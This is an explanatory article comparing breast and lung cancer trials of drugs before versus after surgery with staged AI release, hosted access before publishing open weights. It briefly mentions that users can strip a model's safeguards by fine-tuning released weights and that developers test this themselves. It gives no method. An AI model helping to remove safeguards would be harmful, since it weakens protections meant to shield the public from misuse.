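# Neoadjuvant cancer treatment as a model for testing AI systems before irreversible release

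## What is neoadjuvant therapy, and how could it inform an AI release?

Neoadjuvant therapy is drug treatment that a cancer patient receives before the main operation. The drugs are usually chemotherapy, but they can also be hormone-blocking drugs or immunotherapy. Drug treatment after the operation is called adjuvant therapy. Doctors have given drugs before surgery for some breast cancers since the 1970s, and researchers have since run large trials in breast and lung cancer to test whether that order helps.

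Those trials are relevant to how a company releases an AI model. The company can let people use the model on its own servers, where it can change the model or switch it off. It can also publish the model for anyone to download, and then nobody can take it back. Trying the reversible option first seems sensible, as giving drugs before surgery did, but the trials supported only some of the reasons for giving drugs first.

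### One patient, two routes

A woman might have a breast tumour four centimetres across that a surgeon can remove only by taking the whole breast, an operation called a mastectomy. Scans show no cancer elsewhere, but deposits of cancer cells too small for scans to detect, known as micrometastases, may already be growing in her bones or liver.

On the older route, she has the operation within weeks. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, measures the tumour and counts how many lymph nodes from the armpit contain cancer. She then has several cycles of chemotherapy over several months to kill any micrometastases. Because the tumour has already been removed, her doctors can't see whether the drugs shrink it. If the drugs don't work against her cancer, she and her doctors find out only when the disease returns, possibly years later.

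On the other route, a needle biopsy confirms the cancer and chemotherapy starts with the tumour still in place. Doctors keep measuring the tumour, by hand or with mammography. *Long-term outcomes for neoadjuvant versus adjuvant chemotherapy in early breast cancer* (Asselain, Barlow and colleagues, 2018) defines a complete response as no clinical sign of disease and a partial response as shrinkage of at least half. Anything less, including growth, counts as stable or progressive disease. The patient still has surgery at the end, and the pathologist can then see what the drugs did. If the tumour has shrunk enough, the surgeon may be able to remove the lump and leave the breast (breast-conserving surgery).

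The best finding at that stage is a pathological complete response, meaning that the tissue the surgeon removed contains no invasive cancer. Definitions vary slightly, for instance on whether the lymph nodes must also be clear. A pathological complete response is a far stricter standard than no longer being able to feel the tumour. Bonadonna and Valagussa (1999), in *Chemioterapia primaria nel carcinoma mammario operabile*, describe 536 patients at the national cancer institute in Milan. The tumour had disappeared on clinical examination in 16% of them, but only 3% had no cancer cells left under the microscope.

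### Why surgery came first, and what changed

The older order followed from a theory of how breast cancer spreads. The American surgeon William Halsted held that it moved outward into neighbouring tissue, then the lymph nodes, and only after that to the rest of the body. If he was right, a wide enough operation done early enough would remove all the cancer, and delaying surgery for other treatment would be a risk. Halsted's radical mastectomy took the breast, the chest muscles and the armpit nodes, and surgeons performed it on more than 90% of patients until 1970, according to *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer*. Reviews disagree about how well it worked. That review credits the operation with raising five-year survival from 13% to 40%, while Raut and Chordiya (2010), in *NEO adjuvant chemotherapy in breast cancer*, say survival stayed at 15–20% despite ever more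 radical surgery.

Research in the 1960s undermined the theory. Bernard Fisher's group in the United States found that the lymphatic and blood systems are too closely connected to serve as separate routes of spread, and other researchers showed that many patients already had micrometastases at diagnosis. No operation could cure those patients, however much tissue it removed, but drugs might. Researchers first added drugs after surgery because, in animals, they worked better when there was less cancer to kill. *The History of Early Breast Cancer Treatment* gives a similar rationale, reporting that drugs given after surgery improved outcomes in the laboratory, probably by destroying micrometastases.

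Doctors first gave drugs before surgery to women whose breast cancer surgeons could not operate on. In 1973 the Milan institute started giving chemotherapy first to patients with locally advanced tumours, which had grown extensively in the breast and the tissue around it. Bonadonna and Valagussa recall that the aims were to shrink the tumour quickly enough for radiotherapy or an operation, and to lengthen survival. Krishna and Srinath (2026), in *Neoadjuvant systemic therapy and the evolution of axillary management in breast cancer*, credit the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas alongside Milan. Giving chemotherapy first had little downside for these women, since many of them had no immediate operation to postpone.

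The early results looked excellent, but the evidence was weak. Bonadonna and Valagussa cite a review in which about 30% of patients survived five years after local treatment alone, against about 60% when chemotherapy came first. An MD Anderson series, *Treatment of locoregionally advanced breast cancer with surgery* (1983), reported a median of 25 months free of disease with chemotherapy, against 11 without it. Most of this work was not randomised, and the MD Anderson doctors compared their patients with earlier ones, so other improvements in care could explain part of the gap. More fundamentally, these studies compared chemotherapy with no chemotherapy, so they could not show that it works better before an operation than after one.

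Even so, the practice spread in the 1980s to tumours that surgeons could have removed straight away. Accounts of the motive differ. Asselain and colleagues say the main reason was to allow breast-conserving surgery. Gampenrieder, Rinnerthaler and Greil (2013), in *Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy and Targeted Therapy in Breast Cancer*, say the randomised trials set out to improve long-term outcomes by exposing hidden disease to drugs sooner. A French trial, *Neoadjuvant chemotherapy for operable breast carcinoma larger than 3 cm* (1999), fits the surgical account better, because the Bordeaux investigators wanted to test the method in operable tumours too big for immediate breast-conserving surgery. Both motives probably played a part. In 2002 a commentary, *Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy for Operable Breast Cancer*, suggested that the strongest rationale might instead be the information that a shrinking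 tumour provides.

### What each purpose needs by way of evidence

Treatment before surgery may act earlier on hidden spread, allow a smaller operation, and show whether the drugs work, but a regimen can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

Laboratory studies gave good reason to treat early. In mice with mammary tumours, Fisher's group found that the remaining metastases multiplied faster within 24 hours of the main tumour's removal, and continued to do so for seven to ten days. A dose of the chemotherapy drug cyclophosphamide before the operation prevented this surge, and the animals lived longer. Goldie and Coldman also argued for early treatment on theoretical grounds, because the number of drug-resistant cells rises as a tumour grows. But giving drugs first delays surgery, and Asselain and colleagues warn that the delay might give a cancer more chance to spread, particularly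 if it resists the drugs. Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. Finding out takes a sequencing trial, in which both groups get the same treatment but in a different order, and then years of counting distant recurrences and deaths. When Asselain and colleagues pooled ten such trials, mortality was about the same either way.

Researchers can tell sooner whether the operation gets smaller, since they need only compare what surgeons did in each group. It is harder to tell whether the smaller operation was enough. According to the 2002 commentary, some tumours thin out instead of shrinking towards their centre, leaving pockets of living cells around the old edge. A surgeon who cuts close to the remaining lump may miss these cells. A trial therefore has to count cancers that return in the breast as well as breasts saved, and the ten pooled trials did find more local recurrence when chemotherapy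 came before surgery.

The remaining purpose, information, matters most for the comparison with AI. *Neoadjuvant systemic therapy for breast cancer* (Zaborowski and Wong, 2023) describes how surgery after drug treatment lets doctors assess the tumour's sensitivity to the drugs in the patient's own body. Patients with a pathological complete response tend to live longer, but perhaps they had cancers that would have gone better under most treatments. The link between response and survival may therefore only reflect the tumour's biology, as the 2002 commentary notes. Gampenrieder and colleagues distinguish between using response to predict how an individual patient will fare and using it as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that researchers use in place of survival when they compare treatments. Response can predict a patient's outcome without being a valid surrogate, since a new drug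 might produce more complete responses without anyone living longer.

The measurable tumour's response to treatment may also be a poor guide to how deposits too small to measure respond. Raut and Chordiya list this among the drawbacks of neoadjuvant therapy, and *Machine-learning and mechanistic modeling of metastatic breast cancer after neoadjuvant treatment* offers an example from animal experiments. The data matched a mathematical model in which the treatment halted only the main tumour well, but clearly did not match one in which it also halted the metastases. A drug like that could allow a patient to have a smaller operation but do little about the metastases, which are most likely to kill her.

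### The same order in an AI release

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model) and get back only the output. The developer can watch for abuse, correct the model for everyone at once, cut off a customer or withdraw the model entirely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses this kind of control as "structured access".

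Open weights are weights that a developer has published for download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only the users who install it. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, and the developer cannot see them do this.

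Staged release lies between these. A developer grants access in steps and can learn from each before taking the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says the time between steps is for monitoring malicious use and studying possible harms, which takes weeks, months or sometimes years. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the closest AI counterpart to drugs before surgery. The developer first offers the model through an API, to trusted partners or to the public, and looks for dangerous features. It may then do more safety training, and it publishes the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

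| Cancer treatment | AI release | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Publishing the weights | Nobody can reverse the step |
| Drug treatment before surgery | Hosted access | Someone can stop or change it partway |
| Tumour response | Findings from use, such as abuse or unexpected abilities | Evidence arrives before the final step |
| Cancer growth during treatment | Costs of delay | Waiting can do harm of its own |

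Delay can also do harm, as the last row shows. In a meta-analysis that Raut and Chordiya summarise, 4.3% of women needed more radical surgery than planned because the tumour had grown during chemotherapy. With AI, delay harms people whom hosted access does not serve. Tse and colleagues mention researchers who need the weights to study a model's inner workings, organisations whose data must stay on their own premises, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. The "reversible" stage also cannot be fully undone. Chemotherapy can do lasting damage, and withdrawing a hosted model does not return money already lost to a fraud committed with it.

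This is an argument by analogy. It is not an established method of evaluating AI systems, and a breast cancer trial is no evidence about how a language model will behave. The analogy is also loose in places, because an operation removes a danger, while publishing weights may create one. Developers can still use the set of conditions that any plan to try the reversible step first has to meet, which doctors had to check one at a time.

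Our patient should end up no worse off for having had her drugs first. Similarly, an AI developer's hosted period should not burden users and researchers more than its findings justify, or make the eventual release more dangerous than an immediate one would have been.

The early result must also predict the outcome that matters. A shrinking breast tumour may reveal little about cancer cells in the liver. Similarly, six months of hosted use can show that users did little harm while the safeguards were in place and the developer was logging use. Publication removes both, and someone who intends to fine-tune the safeguards away cannot do so until then.

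A bad result must also be able to change the decision. Gampenrieder and colleagues say one advantage of early treatment is that doctors can stop a drug that is not working and spare the patient its side effects, although they saw no proof yet that switching to another drug helped. A developer has the same option only if it is still deciding whether to publish the weights when the findings come in. If it has promised to publish them on a fixed date and will do so whatever the hosted period reveals, the findings may still help it write better documentation, but they won't affect the decision to release.

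## Does the same chemotherapy work better before breast surgery than after it?

Women with operable breast cancer lived about as long whether they had chemotherapy before surgery or after it. The best evidence comes from Asselain and colleagues, part of a group that pools breast cancer trials worldwide. They found 16 randomised trials begun before 2005 that compared the two orders, and obtained individual patients' records from ten. Those ten trials included 4,756 of the roughly 5,250 women in all 16. The 4,756 women joined between 1983 and 2002, and their median follow-up was nine years.

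Women were randomly assigned to have chemotherapy before or after surgery. Both groups had the same drugs, although in four trials the chemotherapy-first group had part of its course after the operation. Asselain and colleagues grouped patients by their tumour size before any treatment. Otherwise they might have compared a woman whose tumour had shrunk from five centimetres to two with one whose tumour had never been larger than two.

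Among women who had chemotherapy first and whose response doctors recorded, 69% had tumours that shrank by at least half, including 28% whose tumours could no longer be found on examination. Doctors avoided removing the whole breast in 65% of the chemotherapy-first group and 49% of the surgery-first group. The table restates the results per 1,000 women in each group, with recurrences and deaths counted over 15 years.

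| Per 1,000 women | Chemotherapy first | Surgery first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had breast-conserving treatment | 650 | 490 | 160 more |
| Cancer returned in the breast, chest wall or nearby lymph nodes | 214 | 159 | 55 more |
| Cancer returned elsewhere in the body | 382 | 380 | 2 more |
| Died of breast cancer | 344 | 337 | 7 more |
| Died of any cause | 409 | 412 | 3 fewer |

None of the last three differences was statistically significant, but that does not prove the order makes no difference. For breast cancer deaths, the hazard ratio (the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other) was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.18. Applied to the surgery-first group's 337 deaths per 1,000, that interval runs from about 15 fewer deaths with chemotherapy first to nearly 50 more. The trials therefore make a large survival benefit from giving these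 drugs first very unlikely, but they do not rule out a small benefit or a modest harm.

The 55 extra local recurrences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), and the rate stayed higher for ten years. An extra 160 women kept a breast, so there was about one more local recurrence for every three breasts saved, though not necessarily in the same women.

### How a good response led to too little surgery

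In two French trials, at the Institut Bergonié in Bordeaux and the Institut Curie in Paris, many women whose tumours responded well had radiotherapy without surgery. After ten years, cancer had returned locally in 33.7% of the chemotherapy-first groups and 20.4% of the comparison groups, a difference of 13.3 percentage points. In the other eight trials, investigators scheduled surgery for everyone, regardless of response. The ten-year local recurrence rates in those trials were 15.1% and 11.9%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points.

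The eight trials with scheduled surgery also had a significant excess of local recurrence, so skipped operations don't seem to explain all of it. The local recurrence rate was 28% higher with chemotherapy first in those eight trials and 62% higher in the two French trials. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Gampenrieder and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of nine trials that attributed the excess mainly to trials with skipped operations.

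The French trials are also a poor test of leaving surgery out. At the Institut Curie, 51% of the chemotherapy-first group had radiotherapy alone, but so did 46% of the comparison group. In Bordeaux, the comparison group had a mastectomy straight away, so the trial compared a mixture of smaller treatments with the largest operation. *Neoadjuvant chemotherapy for operable breast carcinoma larger than 3 cm* reports that 63% of the chemotherapy-first women in Bordeaux had breast-conserving treatment, but the proportion had fallen to 45% after about ten years. Survival was the same in both groups.

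Smaller operations probably explain much of the excess local recurrence in the other trials. A third of the women whose doctors had originally planned a mastectomy kept the breast after chemotherapy. Across all the trials, giving chemotherapy first raised the local recurrence rate by 66% among women with a planned mastectomy and by 14% among women with a planned lumpectomy, although the difference between these effects was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Surgeons may also have had trouble finding the edges of a tumour that had shrunk or broken up. Less radiotherapy is unlikely to be the cause, because trial reports suggest that the chemotherapy-first groups had, if anything, more of it. Asselain and colleagues recommend marking the tumour's position carefully, examining the removed tissue in detail and giving appropriate radiotherapy.

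In NSABP B-18, an American trial and the largest of the ten, 247 women had tumours that disappeared on examination after chemotherapy. Wolmark's figures in *Preoperative Chemotherapy, NSABP Protocols B-18 and B-27* show that 159 of them still had invasive cancer when pathologists looked at the tissue. If surgeons had relied on the examination and skipped the operation, they would have left that cancer in place.

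Across the pooled trials, women whose tumours disappeared on examination had far fewer distant recurrences and deaths than women whose tumours barely changed, but their cancer came back locally about as often. Doctors had spared the breast in 83% of the women with complete responses and 42% of those with little or no response. The smaller operations most likely offset any local advantage the response had given.

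A developer could make a similar mistake if it saw no problems during six months of hosted access and therefore published the model without the last round of tests. In those tests, its own staff try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### Why responders lived longer when the group did not

The B-18 trial began in 1988 and assigned 1,523 women to four cycles of chemotherapy with doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide, either before or after surgery. About three quarters had no sign of cancer in their lymph nodes on examination, so most were less seriously ill than the patients on whom doctors had first tried chemotherapy before surgery.

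Women whose tumours responded more fully to chemotherapy before surgery were less likely to relapse. *Effect of preoperative chemotherapy on the outcome of women* (1998) reports that 85.7% of those with a pathological complete response were free of relapse after five years, compared with 76.9% where the tumour had vanished on examination but invasive cells remained, 68.1% after a partial response and 63.9% after no response. These figures alone do not show that giving chemotherapy before surgery saves lives.

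But survival in the two randomised groups was almost identical. At nine years it was 69% with chemotherapy first and 70% with surgery first, according to *Preoperative chemotherapy in patients with operable breast cancer* (2001). By the 16-year analysis that Wolmark presented, about 41% of each group had died. Among the women who had chemotherapy first, 14 of the 86 with a pathological complete response died (16%), compared with 263 of the 599 without one (44%).

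These results fit together if the response mostly sorted the women by how well they were going to do. Take 1,000 women who have chemotherapy first, and suppose that 13% have a pathological complete response, as in B-18:

- Of the 130 women with a complete response, 16% die, which is 21 deaths.
- Of the other 870 women, 44% die, which is 383 deaths.
- The total is 404 deaths.

Suppose 1,000 similar women have surgery first. About 130 of them also have tumours that the drugs would have cleared, but nobody can tell which women they are because the tumours have already been removed. All of them have the same chemotherapy afterwards, and 21 of the 130 die, along with 383 of the others. The total is again 404. Death rates differ just as widely between the two kinds of patient as they did in the first group, but doctors can see the difference only when the drugs come first.

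The drugs may still have helped the responders a great deal. A pathological complete response predicted a better outcome even after the B-18 investigators adjusted for what they knew about each woman at the start, so some tumours may have been more sensitive to chemotherapy. Those women could have benefited just as much from the same drugs after surgery. Krishna and Srinath also interpret the B-18 pattern as a sign of prognosis and see no benefit from giving chemotherapy first.

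Knowing how the tumour responded did not improve the forecasts much. A surgeon who operates first gets other information, such as how many lymph nodes contain cancer before any drug has reached them. The B-18 investigators built a forecasting model for each group. The model that included tumour response separated women with good and bad prospects about as well as the model for the surgery-first group. Giving chemotherapy first also obscured some of the lymph node information. At surgery, 60% of women who had already had the drugs had clear nodes, against 42% of those who had not, so the surgeon could no longer always tell which women had started with cancer there.

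The next trial, B-27, tested whether a stronger treatment that produced more complete responses would also save more lives. All 2,411 women had the B-18 drugs before surgery, and one group also had four cycles of docetaxel before surgery. *Preoperative chemotherapy* (2008) reports that docetaxel doubled pathological complete responses, from 13% to 26%, without significantly improving survival. Women with a complete response again outlived the others. In the example above, a drug that cleared the breast tumours of another 130 women but did nothing to their hidden metastases would double the number of responders, but 404 women would still die. However, B-27 does not rule out a modest benefit from docetaxel, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.93 in its favour.

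Judging a staged release by its successes can lead to the same mistake. Suppose that AI models that behave well under hosted access later cause little harm as open weights, while models that behave badly go on to cause more. The hosted period would then be a good way to sort models, but it would not have made any of them safer. To credit the hosted period with preventing harm, a developer would have to show that what it learned during that period led it to change or withhold a model.

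### Could an earlier start still have helped?

Asselain and colleagues do not rule out a moderate benefit from giving chemotherapy early. The chemotherapy-first groups had less surgery, and the resulting harm may have hidden a benefit against distant disease. In trials of radiotherapy after surgery, preventing four local recurrences prevented about one breast cancer death. At that rate, the 55 extra local recurrences per 1,000 women would cause about 14 extra deaths, but the trials recorded seven. Giving chemotherapy earlier might have prevented the other seven, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Settling the question would require a large trial that gave both groups the same surgery and radiotherapy.

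The first results of the Institut Curie trial, in 1994, seemed to show the benefit that the theory predicted. Among 390 premenopausal women, survival was significantly better with chemotherapy before surgery (p = 0.04). *Short and long-term effects on survival in breast cancer patients* (1999) reports that the difference had disappeared in an update a year later (p = 0.18).

In B-18, the effect of treatment order on survival also appeared to depend on age. The hazard ratio for death was 0.81 in women under 50, in favour of chemotherapy first, and 1.23 in older women, in favour of surgery first. Neither result was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = 0.01). Wolmark (2007), in *Pre-Op Therapy in Breast Cancer*, had no explanation for the finding and said it had become "more significantly enigmatic" with longer follow-up. Only the older women received tamoxifen,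 a hormone-blocking drug, but they received it whichever treatment came first, so it does not obviously explain why the order should matter. Unless other studies confirm it, this finding is a weak basis for choosing the order by age.

The order of treatment does not seem to affect survival in women with larger tumours either. Ghasemi and Brackstone (2024), in *The Impact of Neoadjuvant versus Adjuvant Chemotherapy on Survival Outcomes*, extracted the records of 779 women with locally advanced cancer from six randomised trials. Survival was 49.6% with chemotherapy first and 49.8% with surgery first. B-18 and the Bordeaux trial supplied many of those patients, so this is partly a closer look at the same evidence.

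Ghasemi and Brackstone also checked how often chemotherapy delayed surgery at their own Canadian hospital. Of 563 patients, 31 waited more than eight weeks after their last dose, and side effects caused the delay in only 13. The records excluded patients whose cancer had grown too far for surgery, but Ghasemi and Brackstone cite another series in which this happened to seven of 1,928 patients. In the same series, three women could no longer have a breast-conserving operation because their cancer grew during treatment. That is far below the 4.3% in the meta-analysis that Raut and Chordiya summarise, and differences in drugs or patients may explain some of the gap. These harms matter to the women who suffer them, even though they are too rare to change a trial's average result much.

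### Old drugs and newer comparisons

The ten trials tested treatments that doctors have since improved. Only one trial, with 902 women, combined an anthracycline (the drug class that includes doxorubicin) with a taxane (the class that includes docetaxel). Nobody received trastuzumab, an antibody against HER2, a protein that some breast cancers make in excess. The trials also predate immunotherapy for breast cancer. *Optimizing Post-Neoadjuvant Treatment in Early Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* adds that imaging, surgery and radiotherapy have improved, which might reduce the excess of local recurrences today.

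A more important limit for the comparison with AI is that doctors in these trials made little use of the tumour's response when choosing later drugs. The response often changed the operation, but the protocol set the chemotherapy in advance, and a woman whose tumour had not responded did not usually get different drugs. The trials therefore cannot show what doctors might gain by acting on the response. Later trials tested this by changing treatment after a poor result.

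Ghasemi and Brackstone doubt that anyone will repeat such trials. Recent comparisons use records of patients whose doctors chose the order of treatment, and in several of them, giving chemotherapy first appears harmful. These studies cover hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancers, meaning that hormones can drive their growth and they do not make excess HER2. Chemotherapy seldom clears these tumours completely.

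Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term outcomes for neoadjuvant versus adjuvant chemotherapy in operable breast cancer patients*, used American registry data to match 3,591 women who had chemotherapy first with the same number who had surgery first. Five-year survival was 87.4% with chemotherapy first and 91.8% with surgery first. The matching covered age, recorded stage, tumour grade and several other characteristics, but the registry had no details of the chemotherapy, hormone treatment or how fast the tumours were growing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have chosen chemotherapy first for cancers that worried them for reasons the registry did not record.

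Wei and colleagues found that even women whose tumours shrank before surgery had a death rate 31% higher than women who had surgery first. Responders should do better than an unsorted group, because they exclude the women with the most resistant tumours. Since they did worse, the two groups probably differed before treatment began, although Wei and colleagues also suggest that shrinkage may be a poor guide to how these particular cancers behave.

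A German analysis has a similar problem, which its adjustments may have made worse. Beierlein, Häberle and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive disease‐free and overall survival after (neo)adjuvant chemotherapy in postmenopausal patients*, compared 177 women who had chemotherapy before surgery with 874 who had it afterwards. Five-year survival was 89% in the first group and 93% in the second. Adjusting for age, tumour size, lymph nodes and other factors raised the hazard ratio for death from 1.75 to 2.13. But tumour size and lymph node status were assessed at surgery, when 9% of the women who had chemotherapy first had no invasive tumour left in the breast. The adjustment therefore risked treating tumours that had shrunk as equivalent to tumours that had always been small, an error that Asselain and colleagues avoided. Beierlein and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating.

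Other observational studies found no such harm. Wei and colleagues cite a Swedish study of 14,459 patients in which survival was similar whether chemotherapy came before or after surgery. In *Is neoadjuvant chemotherapy necessary for T2N0-1M0 hormone receptor-positive/HER2-negative breast cancer patients*, surgery first looked better, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers matched the groups. The study also reports that women who did not respond to chemotherapy died at 3.7 times the rate of the surgery-first group. That comparison is biased against giving chemotherapy first, because the surgery-first group also included women whose tumours would have responded well.

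## Why do lung cancer trials show a larger benefit from treatment before surgery?

The lung cancer trials show a larger benefit mainly because they added an effective new drug. In the breast cancer trials, both groups had the same chemotherapy, either before or after surgery. CheckMate 816 was the first large trial to show a benefit from immunotherapy before lung surgery. Both groups had chemotherapy before the operation and one group also had nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, so the trial measured what nivolumab added. No group received nivolumab after surgery instead, so the trial can't show whether giving it first was better.

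Whether immunotherapy is given before or after surgery may still matter. There is a plausible biological reason for this, and a melanoma trial also suggests it, but that trial has weaknesses and its result may not apply to lung cancer.

### What CheckMate 816 tested

CheckMate 816 compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus nivolumab before surgery in 358 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, which makes up about 85% of lung cancers. The patients had stage IB to IIIA tumours that surgeons expected to be able to remove. All were due to have three cycles of platinum-based chemotherapy, three weeks apart, and then an operation within six weeks. Half also received nivolumab in each cycle. Most of the figures below come from *Safety profiles of current and emerging neoadjuvant immune-modulatory and combination strategies* (Berjaoui, Siu and colleagues, 2026), and the median times come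 from *Neoadjuvant, Perioperative, and Adjuvant Immunotherapy* (Gathers, Oswalt and colleagues, 2025).

| | Nivolumab and chemotherapy | Chemotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological complete response | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Median event-free survival, first analysis | 31.6 months | 20.8 months |
| Alive after five years | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Had the planned operation | 83.2% | 75.4% |

Event-free survival is the time until the cancer grows, prevents surgery or returns, or the patient dies. Its hazard ratio was 0.63, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.91. The evidence for longer overall survival is weaker. *Unlocking the potential of immunotherapy* (Patel, Gainor and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.72, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.998, which barely excludes 1, the value for no effect.

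Extra treatment after the operation doesn't explain the difference, because the nivolumab group had less of it. Doctors could give either group more chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and *Immunotherapy in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC)* reports that 11.9% of the nivolumab group had some, against 22.2% of the group that had chemotherapy alone. Surgeons also removed a whole lung less often in the nivolumab group (17%) than in the other group (25%), according to Medicine Matters.

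As in breast cancer, patients with a complete response lived longer. JNCCN 360 reports that 95.3% of those in the nivolumab group were alive after five years, against 55.7% of patients in that group without a complete response. Per 1,000 patients, the deaths within five years work out roughly as follows:

- With nivolumab, 240 patients have a complete response and 11 of them die. Of the other 760, 337 die. The total is 348 deaths.
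- With chemotherapy alone, 450 patients die.

The same calculation for the B-18 breast cancer trial gave equal totals, because tumour response only indicated which women were likely to do well. For lung cancer, the totals differ by about 100 deaths. Since patients were randomly assigned to receive nivolumab or not, the drug itself probably prevented most of those deaths.

Nivolumab may have helped some of the 760 without a complete response, even though they did only about as well as the chemotherapy-alone group as a whole (55.7% against 55.0%). The complete responders may have had a better outlook from the start, in which case the remaining patients would have done worse than average without nivolumab.

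Other lung trials have a similar design. Lehner, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Pre- or Perioperative Immunotherapy Combined with Chemotherapy Versus Chemotherapy Alone*, reviewed 16 studies in which both groups had chemotherapy around surgery and one also had immunotherapy. Survival outcomes were better with immunotherapy in all 16, though the difference was not always statistically significant. These studies are good evidence for adding immunotherapy, but none of them tests whether treatment works better before surgery than after it.

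A developer could similarly confuse the effect of a new safeguard with the effect of a hosted period before release. If it introduces a new misuse filter and its first six-month hosted period together, and then sees fewer incidents than after its previous release, it can't tell which change made the difference. To find out, it would have to use the same filter with and without the hosted period.

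### Does the order of chemotherapy matter in lung cancer?

Until immunotherapy became available, doctors who treated lung cancer before surgery relied on chemotherapy. *Preoperative chemotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer* (2014) pooled the individual records of 2,385 patients from 15 randomised trials. Adding chemotherapy before surgery raised five-year survival from 40% to 45%. These trials again compared drugs with no drugs. Chemotherapy after surgery gives about the same benefit, a gain of 5.4 percentage points in a separate meta-analysis cited by Gathers and colleagues.

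The similar gains suggest that order makes little difference, but the two groups of patients may have differed. An attempt to match them in the 2014 analysis failed. The trials of chemotherapy before surgery recorded each cancer's stage before the operation, while the trials of chemotherapy after surgery recorded the stage pathologists found in the removed tissue. Among patients who had surgery alone, the two methods agreed only about 60% of the time.

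One result did seem to favour early chemotherapy. After five years, it raised the proportion of patients free of distant recurrence from 60% to 70%, whereas chemotherapy after surgery produced a gain of five percentage points in the earlier trials. The investigators suggested that early chemotherapy might be better at destroying micrometastases. The breast cancer trials failed to confirm that theory, and here it depends on comparing two sets of trials that the investigators could not match.

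The investigators also dealt with a timing problem that affects any such comparison. Patients who go straight to surgery can have a recurrence as soon as they recover, while patients on chemotherapy still have their original tumour, so counting recurrences from the first day could make chemotherapy look better than it is. The investigators began counting events for both groups six months after randomisation, when everyone should have finished treatment, and treated any earlier event as if it had happened at six months.

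Comparisons of AI releases need similar care. If a developer publishes one model immediately and a similar one after six months of hosted access, then a year after both were ready, the first has had twelve months of unrestricted use and the second has had six. The second model might have fewer reported harms just because it has had less unrestricted use.

The NATCH trial directly compared chemotherapy before surgery with chemotherapy after it. Spanish researchers assigned 624 patients with early-stage lung cancer to surgery alone, three cycles of chemotherapy before surgery, or the same three cycles afterwards. After five years, 38.3% of patients assigned to chemotherapy before surgery were alive and free of disease, compared with 36.6% of those assigned to chemotherapy afterwards and 34.1% of those assigned to surgery alone. None of these differences was statistically significant.

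The NATCH trial was too small to settle whether survival differed between its two chemotherapy groups, so the investigators did not publish a direct comparison, but they supplied one for the 2014 meta-analysis. The hazard ratio for death was 0.93, slightly favouring chemotherapy before surgery, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.23. A second trial, with 198 patients, found no significant difference in disease-free survival either. The lung trials provide much less evidence than the ten pooled breast cancer trials, and their results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit or a real harm.

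NATCH did find that patients were more likely to complete chemotherapy if it was planned before surgery, with 90.4% finishing all three cycles, compared with 60.9% of those due to have it afterwards. Other trials show a similar gap. An average of 85% of patients received all their planned chemotherapy in ten trials that gave it before surgery, compared with 62% in 14 trials that gave it afterwards. People recovering from a major lung operation may find chemotherapy harder to tolerate.

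The gap in completion had little effect on outcomes because the drugs were only modestly effective. If a full course adds about five percentage points to five-year survival, getting another 30% of patients to complete it would add about one and a half points overall. A trial with about 200 patients in each group could not detect that difference. With a more effective drug, the same gap would affect outcomes much more, so treatment before surgery could produce better results simply because more patients get it.

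### Why an intact tumour might help immunotherapy

Timing relative to surgery could matter for immunotherapy in a way that it does not for chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells directly whether or not the main tumour is still there. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab, which are immunotherapy drugs called checkpoint inhibitors, act instead on T cells, the immune cells that can recognise and kill cancer cells. Many cancer cells carry a protein called PD-L1, which switches off a T cell's attack by binding to a receptor on the T cell called PD-1. The drugs block PD-1 so that the attack can continue.

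Checkpoint inhibitors do little unless the patient has T cells that recognise the cancer. The immune system makes these T cells in response to tumour protein fragments called antigens. Other immune cells carry the antigens to nearby lymph nodes, where matching T cells multiply. Surgery removes most of the antigens and often the lymph nodes as well. According to the intact-tumour hypothesis, a checkpoint inhibitor therefore produces more cancer-recognising T cells when the tumour is still in place. Those T cells can then travel through the body and destroy micrometastases, even after the tumour has been removed.

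Some experiments support this. *Neoadjuvant Versus Adjuvant Chemo-Immunotherapy in Early-Stage Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (Komatsu, Patel and Tiersten, 2026) describes animal models of breast cancer in which immunotherapy before surgery increased the number of tumour-specific T cells more than the same treatment after surgery, and had a stronger effect against cancer throughout the body.

The OpACIN trial looked for the same effect in 20 people with melanoma, a skin cancer. All were due to have four courses of nivolumab and ipilimumab, another checkpoint inhibitor. Ten were to have two courses before surgery and two after, and the other ten were to have all four after. Mansour and Schmalbach (2025), in *The Role of Neoadjuvant Immunotherapy*, report that T-cell clones from the tumour expanded more in the blood of patients who started before surgery. This is useful evidence because the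 planned drugs were the same in both groups. But the side effects were so severe that only one patient in each group completed all four courses, and the trial was far too small to compare survival.

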